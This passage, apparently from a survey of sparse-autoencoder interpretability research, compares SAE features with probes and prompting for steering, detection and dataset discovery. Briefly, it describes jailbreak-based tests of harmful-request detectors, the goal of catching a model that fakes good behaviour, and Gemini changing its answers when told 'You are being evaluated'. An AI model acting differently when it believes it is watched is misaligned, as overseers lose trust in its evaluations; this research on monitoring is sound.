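The model didn't refuse any of the test questions, so refusals don't explain the drop. Imperfect reconstruction doesn't explain it either, because the team added the reconstruction error back. Raising the strength from 10 to 12 cut the score on the math problems almost in half and left the MMLU score not far above the 25 percent that guessing would give.

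Other teams have found a similar threshold. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025), scores on MMLU and a harder version of it stayed close to normal up to a steering strength of 50 on that paper's scale, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and were near zero beyond that. This happened with every steering method tested, including ones that don't use an SAE. Khan and colleagues discarded about 24 percent of their results at one layer because the output had become too short, repetitive or incoherent.

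The choice of features matters as well as the steering strength. *CorrSteer* (2025) picks features whose activations correlate with correct answers, and steering with them improved results on several tasks. Steering with the same number of random features reduced accuracy on MMLU to 28.7 percent, and to 6.3 percent when the model wasn't restricted to valid answers. The design of the SAE may also help. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes an SAE whose features can be negative as well as positive, and reports that steering with it lowered MMLU scores less than steering with conventional SAEs.

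### Good detectors and good levers

Goodfire reports that, in its experience, steering works better with smaller, sparser dictionaries from the middle of the model. Detecting things with features is likely to benefit from larger dictionaries that read early or late layers, depending on the task. Goodfire gives no figures for this, but other teams have measured related differences between features.

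In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. For the output score, they turned the feature up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the best of those tokens became.

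Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third tended to have the reverse. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

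A feature from an early layer could detect pirate speech very well but be useless for making the model produce it. Reading the texts that activate the feature wouldn't reveal this, but running the model once with the feature turned up might.

Arad and colleagues found that features with high output scores steered better. This is almost true by definition on one of their measures, which counts how often the promoted tokens appear in the steered text. AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model judges the text, is a fairer test. Keeping only features with high output scores raised the average AxBench score for Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55 out of 2 at layer 20, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The paper reports a larger, two- to threefold improvement because it compares these results with the lower scores that AxBench originally reported for SAEs.

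Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more readable features are better for steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured readability with a detection test of the features' labels. To measure steering, they had a judge rate whether the text contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, then combined the three ratings so that a low rating on any one gives a low score. The judge didn't rate factual accuracy, so the pirate's wrong answer about Andromeda might still have scored well.

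More readable SAEs were somewhat better for steering. The rank correlation between readability and steering performance was 0.30, which means that the more readable SAE was also the better one for steering in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear correlation among those with several hundred active features per token.

The team then looked only at features that strongly changed how confident the model was in its next token. Steering with these features scored 53 percent higher on average than steering with features selected by output score. They tried several subsets of features and kept the best for each SAE, which may overstate the gain. Among these features, the correlation with readability was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

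This study compares whole SAEs by averaging over their features, so it doesn't show whether a readable pirate feature will steer better than an unreadable one from the same SAE. Given its results, though, a high readability score is a poor reason to expect an SAE to be good for steering, especially once someone has picked out its most influential features.

### Features that predict mistakes

A feature can predict what a model will do without causing it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied this with multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to measure how strongly a model prefers one answer to another. They ran two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, on eight datasets and used SAE features to predict which questions the models would get wrong. A classifier that used the features at the end of the prompt gave a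 wrong answer a higher risk of error than a right one in about 72 percent of such pairs.

Many of the predictive features responded to something else, such as the letter of the correct answer, the layout of the prompt, the order of the options or the topic. The team tested for this by asking the same questions with different layouts and orders. Only 2,205 of about 81,000 candidates passed these tests and the other requirements. The team then narrowed these to 55, partly by checking whether each feature's direction points toward the right answer or a wrong one.

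They then changed these features one at a time, setting each to zero, setting it to its average value, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. They chose questions on which the feature was highly active and made the edits either in the question or in the answer options. For comparison, they did the same with random features that were also active.

Editing the selected features moved the model's preference between the right answer and the best wrong one by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random features. It also corrected 0.19 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the random ones. But in more than 41,000 edits, editing the selected features turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. Whether an edit helped or hurt could also depend on the layout of the prompt and the order of the options.

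At the last token of the prompt, random features moved the model's preference more than the selected ones did. The team also adapted HalluSAE, a method for finding features that predict errors, and its features had by far the largest effect at that token, at 1.76. But 95.5 percent of the features HalluSAE relied on failed the tests for layout, order and topic, and they didn't correct significantly more answers. So a feature can have a large effect on the output even if it has little to do with why the model was wrong. The team changed only one feature at a time, so the results don't show whether changing several together could correct more mistakes.

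## Finding and steering known concepts, compared with simpler methods

A probe trained on labeled examples can find pirate talk in a chat log, and a prompt can make Llama talk like a pirate. An SAE takes far more compute to train than a probe, so for tasks like these it should do something the simpler methods can't. Several teams have tested whether it does, using concepts they chose in advance.

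Researchers compare detection methods by collecting texts and labeling each one by whether it contains the concept. They train one classifier on the raw activation vectors and another on the SAE's feature activations, then test both on texts not used in training. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Researchers compare steering methods by giving the model the same instructions with either a feature turned up or a prompt asking for the concept, and having the same judge rate both sets of answers.

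### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two kinds of classifier on 113 datasets. The task in each dataset is to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a tweet is happy, whether a named athlete plays basketball, or whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

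The SAE classifier first picks the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation on a text's last token differs most between the two classes. It then fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those features' activations into a probability. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activation vector and four other standard methods, including a small neural network.

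With many SAEs to try, one of them will beat a baseline on some dataset by luck. The team therefore picked the method with the best validation score on each dataset, and only then looked at its test score. By this measure, an SAE is useful if including it among the candidate methods raises the test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, the SAE classifier had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including it slightly lowered the average test score.

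The team had expected SAEs to help more when the data was poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, and mislabeled up to half of the training examples. SAEs gave no meaningful average gain under any of these conditions, although in some settings the toolbox method picked them on as many as 40 datasets.

SAE classifiers also did worse when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts. In one task, the team trained classifiers to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, then tested them on French translations. The best single feature, labeled as mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

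Whether SAEs outperform probes can depend on how strong the probe is. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that classifiers using each SAE feature's highest activation anywhere in the text slightly outperformed probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAEs beat a probe on the last token rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. They then let the probe use the whole text too, by learning which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7 percent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the study's two lead authors, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

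### What a reconstruction can lose

An SAE computes its features only from the activation vector, so any classifier on the features is also a classifier on the vector, with the encoder as its first step. The best possible classifier on the vector is therefore at least as good as the best possible one on the features or on the reconstruction. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. In practice, an SAE discards some information. If a pirate feature has a threshold of 0.5, encoder sums of 0.1 and 0.4 both become zero, and a classifier that uses only this feature can't distinguish the two vectors.

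But the inequality applies to the best possible classifiers, and a researcher has only one trained on a limited set of examples. With fifty labelled texts and vectors of several thousand entries, many weighted sums will separate the training texts perfectly, and most of them will rely on patterns that occur in those texts by chance. Restricting the classifier to a few features could rule out many of those patterns.

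A linear classifier on features can also detect some concepts that a linear classifier on the vector can't. Suppose a concept is present when the vector's value along some direction is 3 or −3, and absent when it is near 0. No single cutoff on that value separates the two cases, but if the SAE has one feature for each end, a cutoff on the sum of the two features does. So we can't use the inequality to predict which method will generalize better or which will take fewer resources.

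Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) thought SAEs might generalize better. Their task was to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to get a model to comply anyway. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as its word count. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

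An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on this final test. Classifiers using five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on prompts similar to the training data but did worse on new kinds of prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chats narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The team also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original vector. This lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new kinds, so the information the SAE left out mattered mainly when the prompts were unfamiliar.

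### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features, so the SAE had a feature for every concept, at least according to the labels.

For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote responses that contained it, and the Gemma model's ordinary responses served as negative examples. The training set had 144 examples. The test set also had harder negative examples that use a related word in another sense, as a passage about pirated software might for the concept of piracy at sea.

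To score steering, the team had the model respond to ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to test it. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

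The table shows scores averaged over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. The difference of averages is the average vector of texts with the concept minus the average vector of texts without it. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
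| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Most of the SAE's deficit in detection comes from bad labels. When the team ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the training examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a good detector for the concept, but without the expected label. However, a classifier that only counted words did about as well, so the test mostly measures whether a method can detect vocabulary.

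Choosing a better detector didn't help with steering. The linear probe had nearly the best score for detection but a worse score than SAEs for steering. Prompting beat the labelled SAE feature on about 94 percent of concepts, counting ties as half, and the difference of averages beat it on about 59 percent. The average score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for SAEs stayed at about 0.16. If that trend continues, prompting will be further ahead in today's much stronger models.

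The simpler methods need labelled examples, but these are now cheap to generate. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example, so the examples for a concept cost under a cent.

### Better ways to pick and steer a feature

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had used the wrong SAE features. In AxBench, LoRA scored 0.60 and 0.58 at the two layers of Gemma 2 9B, and ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 and 0.40. The SAE features Arad and colleagues kept for their strong effect on the output scored 0.55 and 0.47, which is higher than ReFT-r1 at the later layer and close to LoRA at the earlier one. Prompting is still far ahead at 1.07.

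The comparison favors SAEs because the filter removes concepts as well as features, while the other methods' averages include every concept. In a random sample of features, even a threshold one-tenth of the one used for these scores removed about 60 percent. The higher average doesn't help someone who wants pirate speech if the pirate feature fails the filter.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested the features they had labeled with Stack Exchange tags on AxBench's scale. They chose a separate strength for each feature, using 20 responses at every strength they tried. On several forums the features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench. That is a large improvement, but prompting still scored higher, so the result falls short of their title's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They also used AxBench's published score for LoRA instead of running it on their own concepts. Prompting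 improved when they switched to the simpler tags, and LoRA might have improved too.

Their more convincing result is that their features came close to prompting on the concept rating alone, so the labels usually described what the features make the model write about. Steering lost points mostly on fluency and on following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it more useful for checking a label than for use in a product.

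Anthropic's 2024 chatbot Golden Gate Claude kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, which seems hard to reconcile with AxBench's low scores for steering. An attempt to recreate it with the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that steering is difficult partly because the right strength is hard to find. The best strength was about half the typical length of the layer's activation vectors, or about twice the feature's highest known activation. Slightly weaker steering had almost no effect, and slightly stronger steering produced gibberish. A strength that worked for one question could fail for another.

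At the best strength, the steered model scored 0.44 over 400 instructions, compared with 1.67 for a prompt that told the model to mention the tower in every response. Fixing the feature's value worked better than adding to it, though AxBench had found the reverse for Gemma. Penalizing repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers was barely better than steering one. These results cover only one concept in one model, but they suggest that SAE steering can improve a good deal with careful tuning and still do much worse than a one-paragraph prompt.

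The methods can also be combined. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that features whose directions are close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. Someone with labelled examples could therefore use a probe to find features that ranking by activation would miss.

### SAEBench and its disagreements

Comparisons like these treat SAEs of different designs as one method. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored each one on eight metrics.

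| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | how well a feature's label predicts which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | how well one or a few features detect a given concept |
| Absorption | how often a feature for a word's first letter misses words that narrower features have taken over |
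| RAVEL | whether an edit can move Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing features removes dangerous knowledge of biology and leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether removing a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | whether removing one concept's features harms only the probe for that concept |

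The designs often rank differently on different scores. Matryoshka SAEs were somewhat worse than TopK and BatchTopK at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight scores at ordinary levels of sparsity. SAEs with a plain ReLU had the worst reconstruction, but with more than 200 active features per token they were the best at detecting a concept with a single feature.

Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made features easier to label, but in most designs they also increased absorption and made it harder to remove an unwanted concept with a fixed number of features. The best L0, the average number of active features per token, also depends on the task. Low values often made features more readable, but separating related facts and concepts worked best above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They don't combine the eight scores into one because any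 weighting would be arbitrary and some scores are much noisier than others.

A high score on SAEBench doesn't mean that an SAE beats simpler methods. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines do better on several of the tasks. In sparse probing, every SAE beat single entries of the residual stream, but this is a weak baseline because those entries have no special meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight generations of SAE design on their own tasks and found a slight improvement over time, too small to distinguish from chance.

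### Why Google DeepMind changed its priorities

Smith and colleagues, who had released hundreds of SAEs, ran the harmful-intent experiment to help decide whether to keep improving them. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a model that fakes good behavior, SAEs should already do something useful that other methods can't. After the experiment, the team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority.

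Neel Nanda, a member of the team, gave several reasons for this in an exchange about the post. SAEs had failed on several practical tasks, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues. They had known flaws, such as absorption, missing features and low sensitivity. Their few successes seemed contrived or were about discovering things. Nanda argued that good uses for SAEs would be easier to find if they were as good as people had hoped.

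SAEs did help the project by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data before running the comparison. The correction also helped the linear probes, so the published result somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

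Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment shows. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalize better, because the test also assumes that classifiers generalize better when they use only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues had themselves become less sure of that assumption. Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person read the features and exclude the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, with a language model in place of the person. On two tasks, this raised the AUC on unfamiliar texts by 0.02 and 0.05, far less than the SAE classifiers had lost.

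Google DeepMind later released more SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, which also includes related tools such as transcoders that follow a computation across layers. McDougall and colleagues say the release was prompted by a surge of work using SAEs to study how models carry out complex behavior. They added extra training on chats and a Matryoshka loss, both of which had looked promising in the earlier post.

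### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, try to reconcile these failures with the continuing interest in SAEs. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Where SAEs lost, the researchers started with a concept. They wanted to detect basketball players, make a model talk about a bridge, or remove dangerous knowledge.
2. Where SAEs did well, the concept was the answer. The researchers wanted to know what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers.
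3. For a concept that someone can name beforehand, there are good alternatives. A probe can use everything in the activation vector, and training has made models good at following prompts.
4. Those alternatives are poor at producing a list of candidate concepts, whereas an SAE's dictionary is such a list, learned without labels.

They conclude that the failures with known concepts are little reason to doubt SAEs as tools for discovery. They call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks.

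The distinction fits AxBench and the 113 tasks well. But even when the researcher can name the concept, the alternatives are sometimes weak because good labels are missing. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or not. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. Where they disagreed, a single SAE feature matched the vote much more often than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels did.

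Marks thinks cases like this matter more than discovery. Suppose that in some training data nearly all the nurses are women and nearly all the professors are men, so a classifier of professions learns to rely on gender. The researcher knows gender is the problem but has no labelled data that separates it from profession. Marks and colleagues identified the gender features in such a classifier by reading what each feature responds to, then removed them. Deleting gendered words from the texts later turned out to work well too, so this example is weaker than it first seemed. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs can be useful for known concepts and cite Arad and colleagues' results, among others.

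Simple methods can also lead to discoveries about a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues studied texts by people and by ChatGPT, and found that one of the best SAE features for telling them apart responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too was most active on punctuation. Although they found the pattern with the SAE first, reading the probe's strongest examples would have given them the same clue. An SAE can still list separately the clues that a probe combines into one direction.

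Discovery also depends on labels much more than detection does. In the same study, one feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher with labelled data could use this feature without reading its label, but someone looking for an unknown pattern would see only the label, which doesn't mention Italy. A member of the DeepMind team wrote in reply to Marks that it is still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's activations. Testing this would require running both kinds of method on the same texts without specifying what to look for.

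## Discovering unexpected properties of a dataset

Suppose we have a thousand replies from each of two chatbots and want to know how the replies differ, without knowing what to look for. With an SAE, we can count how often each feature appears in each set and list the features that are more common in one. But we could instead ask a language model to read the replies and suggest differences, so the SAE is worth using only if its list is better or cheaper to produce.

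### From a document to one row of numbers

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Nick Jiang, Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues) compares whole documents by taking each feature's highest activation on any token in a document. The table shows this for an invented three-token reply.

| Token | Pirate speech | Greetings | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arr | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| , | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| matey | 6.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
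| Whole reply | 6.3 | 1.2 | 0 |

The bottom row now represents the reply. The team used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, so their rows have 65,536 entries. To record only which features are present, we can replace every number above zero with 1, which gives 1, 1 and 0 in this example.

The model that reads the texts, called the reader model, doesn't have to be the one that wrote them. Jiang and colleagues had Llama read replies from Grok-4, GPT-5 and many other models, as well as film descriptions and internet comments written by people.

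### Pirate speech in 12 percent of replies

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 prompts, and we count the replies in which each feature is present.

| Feature | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech | 12% | 1% | +11 points |
| Numbered lists | 41% | 38% | +3 points |
| English text | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| Apologies | 6% | 15% | −9 points |

Pirate speech ranks first, although nobody asked about pirates. This is still only a hypothesis about model A's replies. The label may be wrong, so we should read some of the 120 replies or have a language model check all 2,000 for pirate speech.

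A feature may also appear in more of Model A's replies just because those replies are longer. The pirate-speech feature in Gemma 3 is active on about one token in 20,000. If those activations were scattered at random, the feature would appear in 1 percent of 200-token replies and almost 10 percent of 2,000-token replies.

Some differences will be due to chance, because the dictionary is so large. Even if all 65,536 features had the same true rate of 5 percent in both models' replies, well over a hundred would differ by three points or more in a sample of this size. An 11-point gap is far too large to arise this way, but many of the differences in a long list of small ones will be due to chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore argues for pairing a large search for hypotheses with statistical testing on the same scale.

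### Recovering known differences

Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on datasets whose differences they already knew. They had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot replies in 13 tones and compared each rewritten set with the originals. They also compared the film descriptions in each genre with 500 descriptions from outside it. GPT-5 then scored how closely the labels of the top five features matched the true tone or genre, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one.

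The average score was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. For the casual tone, the top feature's label was about slang and informal speech. For the organized tone, the label was about transitions between questions and answers in educational texts, which only hints at the tone. For musicals, the label was about developing a creative scenario, which GPT-5 judged unrelated.

The team also gave both sets of texts directly to GPT-5 and asked it for the main difference between them. Its answers scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres. On these simple comparisons, the SAE had no advantage in quality.

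### What sets Grok-4 apart

In a harder test with no known answer, the team collected replies to 1,000 chat prompts from ten leading models of 2025. They compared each of Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the other nine models, kept up to 200 features whose frequency differed by more than three percentage points, and wrote new labels for those features. Gemini 2.5 Flash merged the labels into at most ten hypotheses, and a language model judged whether each reply fitted each hypothesis.

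Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than any other model, by 20 percentage points. It also invited further interaction more often, by 46 points. For example, one prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket before that question, and answered it under several interpretations.

For comparison, the team had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences between the models' replies to each prompt, then summarized or clustered these lists. Clustering also revealed Grok-4's invitations to continue, with the same 46-point gap. Summarizing revealed Grok-4's tendency to anticipate ambiguities, with an 18-point gap. The study's best-known result therefore didn't require an SAE.

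The lists differed more for GPT-OSS-120B. Only the SAE's list included the garbled characters in this model's replies. The share of replies with such characters was 35 percentage points higher than for any other model, though this may reflect how the replies were stored. Only the language model's lists included GPT-OSS-120B's habit of adding "TL;DR" summaries. Overall, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average than the language model's. They also covered more of what was distinctive about each target when the team compared many models, but about the same or slightly less when there were only two sets of replies.

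A real difference can be easy to misread. When the team added the line "You are being evaluated" to coding problems, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers that stated the problem's objective rose by 23 points. A line about being deployed in production also made the answers more structured, and the share that broke the problem into explicit steps rose by 18 points. Gemini may therefore have been reacting to the presence of an extra line rather than to the idea of a test.

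The clearest advantage of the SAE was its cost. The table shows how many tokens the models processed to generate the hypotheses, in millions.

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarizing | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini with and without an added line | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

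The saving is largest in the first row because Llama has to process each reply only once, and the SAE results can then be reused in any number of comparisons. A language model that compares the replies directly has to process them again each time. Token counts are only a rough guide to price because 2.4 million of the 3.5 million tokens went through Llama 3.3 70B, where a token may not cost the same as in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

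### Features that occur together

The same rows can show which properties tend to appear in the same document. Jiang and colleagues score each pair of features by

score = log (P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))) / −log P(both)

The score is 0 if the features occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they only ever occur together. For example, suppose Croatian text and emojis each appear in 10 of 1,000 documents, and they are the same 10. The fraction inside the first logarithm is 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.01), or 100. The denominator is also log 100, so the score is 1.

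Most high-scoring pairs of features are obvious, such as one for dogs and one for pets, so the team kept only those with very different labels. To test this, they planted unusual texts in a collection of 10,000 documents from the Pile: Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative economic opinions in academic prose. The SAE method recovered pairs for all three, even when the planted texts were a small fraction of 1 percent of the collection.

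A language model that read the documents in ten batches of 1,000 was much less reliable. When 1 percent of the texts were planted, it detected the slang about baseball in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one. At 0.2 percent, it missed both in every batch.

This test favors the SAE because the team knew which keywords to look for among the resulting pairs. A dictionary of 65,536 features has more than two billion pairs, and someone who didn't know the keywords would have to read through a long list of candidates. Some of these are trivial, such as when two badly labeled features are active on the same word. The method did find a useful pattern in real internet comments, where features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion.

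The two features can also come from different texts, such as a prompt and its reply. Across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, the team found that role-play in the prompt was increasingly associated with replies that described objects as if they were people. They then wrote 185 new role-play prompts, and a judge confirmed the trend. GPT-5 described objects this way in almost every reply.

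### "I hope it is correct"

The most convincing example comes from the training data of Tulu-3, an open model made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B (training it further on a smaller dataset). In a sample of 10,000 prompts and replies, Jiang and colleagues found that features for math, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt tended to occur with features for hope in the reply. The replies to many math problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that had generated the data. The language model used for comparison didn't detect the pattern.

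The team knew that the phrase was in the data but not whether Tulu-3 had learned it, so they wrote new prompts that varied in five ways, including whether the problem had several parts and whether it involved a character. Tulu-3 used the phrase, while Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never did. A problem with several parts and a character could trigger it even when the task was to write code, so Tulu-3 had learned to associate the phrase with features of the prompt unrelated to math.

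### Grouping and searching texts

Ordinary text embeddings, which turn a text into a vector that reflects its meaning, tend to group texts by topic. With SAE features, we can choose what to group texts by. Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 solutions to math word problems and kept only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". They measured the similarity of two solutions by dividing the number of features found in both by the number found in at least one. The resulting groups differed in how the solutions were written. Some used "first" and "then", some used "so" and "since", and some went straight through the calculations. Ordinary embeddings grouped the same solutions by subject, such as money or time.

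The team could group artificial news paragraphs by sentiment, but on real tweets they found no choice of features that reproduced the existing sentiment or emotion labels. General-purpose embeddings failed too. One likely reason the features failed is that they all count equally. If a dictionary has many features for sadness and few for surprise, the grouping may separate different kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise.

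SAEs have a similar advantage in search. In a search for text in which a model is stuck in a repetitive loop, an ordinary embedding returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated the same French words over and over. Across six collections of 10,000 texts, SAE search generally matched or beat the alternatives. It did best on chatbot conversations and similar text, the kind Goodfire had trained the SAE on. Combining it with the best ordinary method worked better than either alone.

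### Headlines and speeches

Often we want to know which properties of a text predict something else, such as how many people click on it. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a method for this called HypotheSAEs, described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They use an OpenAI embedding model to turn each text into a single vector of 1,536 numbers, then train a small SAE with about a thousand features on those vectors, rather than on a language model's activations on each token.

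A regression then predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that keeps only a chosen number of them, such as 20. GPT-4o writes a label for each, which becomes a hypothesis. Finally, a cheaper model marks which texts in a separate test set fit each label, and the team checks whether the label still predicts the outcome.

The last step matters because a feature can predict clicks when its label doesn't. The team proved a bound on how much the label can lose:

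gap for the label ≥ gap for the feature − d

A feature's gap is the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the feature. A label's gap is the same difference for the concept in the label. For rare concepts, the label's gap can be smaller than the feature's by at most about 1 minus the label's specificity or sensitivity, whichever is lower. Suppose headlines with a feature win 66 percent of the time and others win 50 percent, a gap of 16 points. If the label's specificity and sensitivity are both 95 percent, the label's gap is at least about 11 points. If both are 80 percent, the label may have no gap at all.

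The headlines came from Upworthy, a news site that had shown different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock did 16 points better. Headlines with a question for the reader did 12 points worse, and those about actions that help a community did 16 points worse. Because the assignment was random, any real difference in clicks must come from the headline. But two headlines usually differ in several ways at once, so an effect attributed to the word "shocked" may be due to something that tends to come with it.

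Movva and colleagues compared their method with three others. BERTopic sorts texts into topics, NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and labels its neurons, and HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from examples. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset, and the table shows how many were statistically significant on new texts.

| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress | Cost for the speeches |
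|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

The significance test corrected for the number of hypotheses, 20, and for overlap between them. HypotheSAEs was well ahead in the number of significant hypotheses, but its lead in predicting the outcome was smaller. On headlines, its 20 hypotheses together had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for NLParam's. Its main advantage is that it produces a wider range of ideas at a low price. The comparison used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now far behind the best language models, so a current model might propose better hypotheses on its own.

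The extra range improved predictions of a speaker's party in congressional speeches from 2005 to 2007. An earlier study had listed 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other, and counting them predicted the party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of them still helped after controlling for the phrases. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret than the phrases. The phrase list linked "oil companies" to Democrats but did not show why, whereas the matching hypothesis was that the speaker criticizes oil companies.

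A pattern across all the speeches may not hold within each topic or period. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can account for each text's topic, period, or other known attributes when selecting the features.

### What a reader model can show

If Llama's pirate feature is active in 12 percent of model A's replies, that is evidence that the replies contain pirate speech, but not evidence of how model A represents pirate speech or whether it has a feature for it at all. The output of a short script that replaces "my" with "me" and adds "arr" to every sentence might well activate Llama's pirate feature, although the script represents nothing about pirates.

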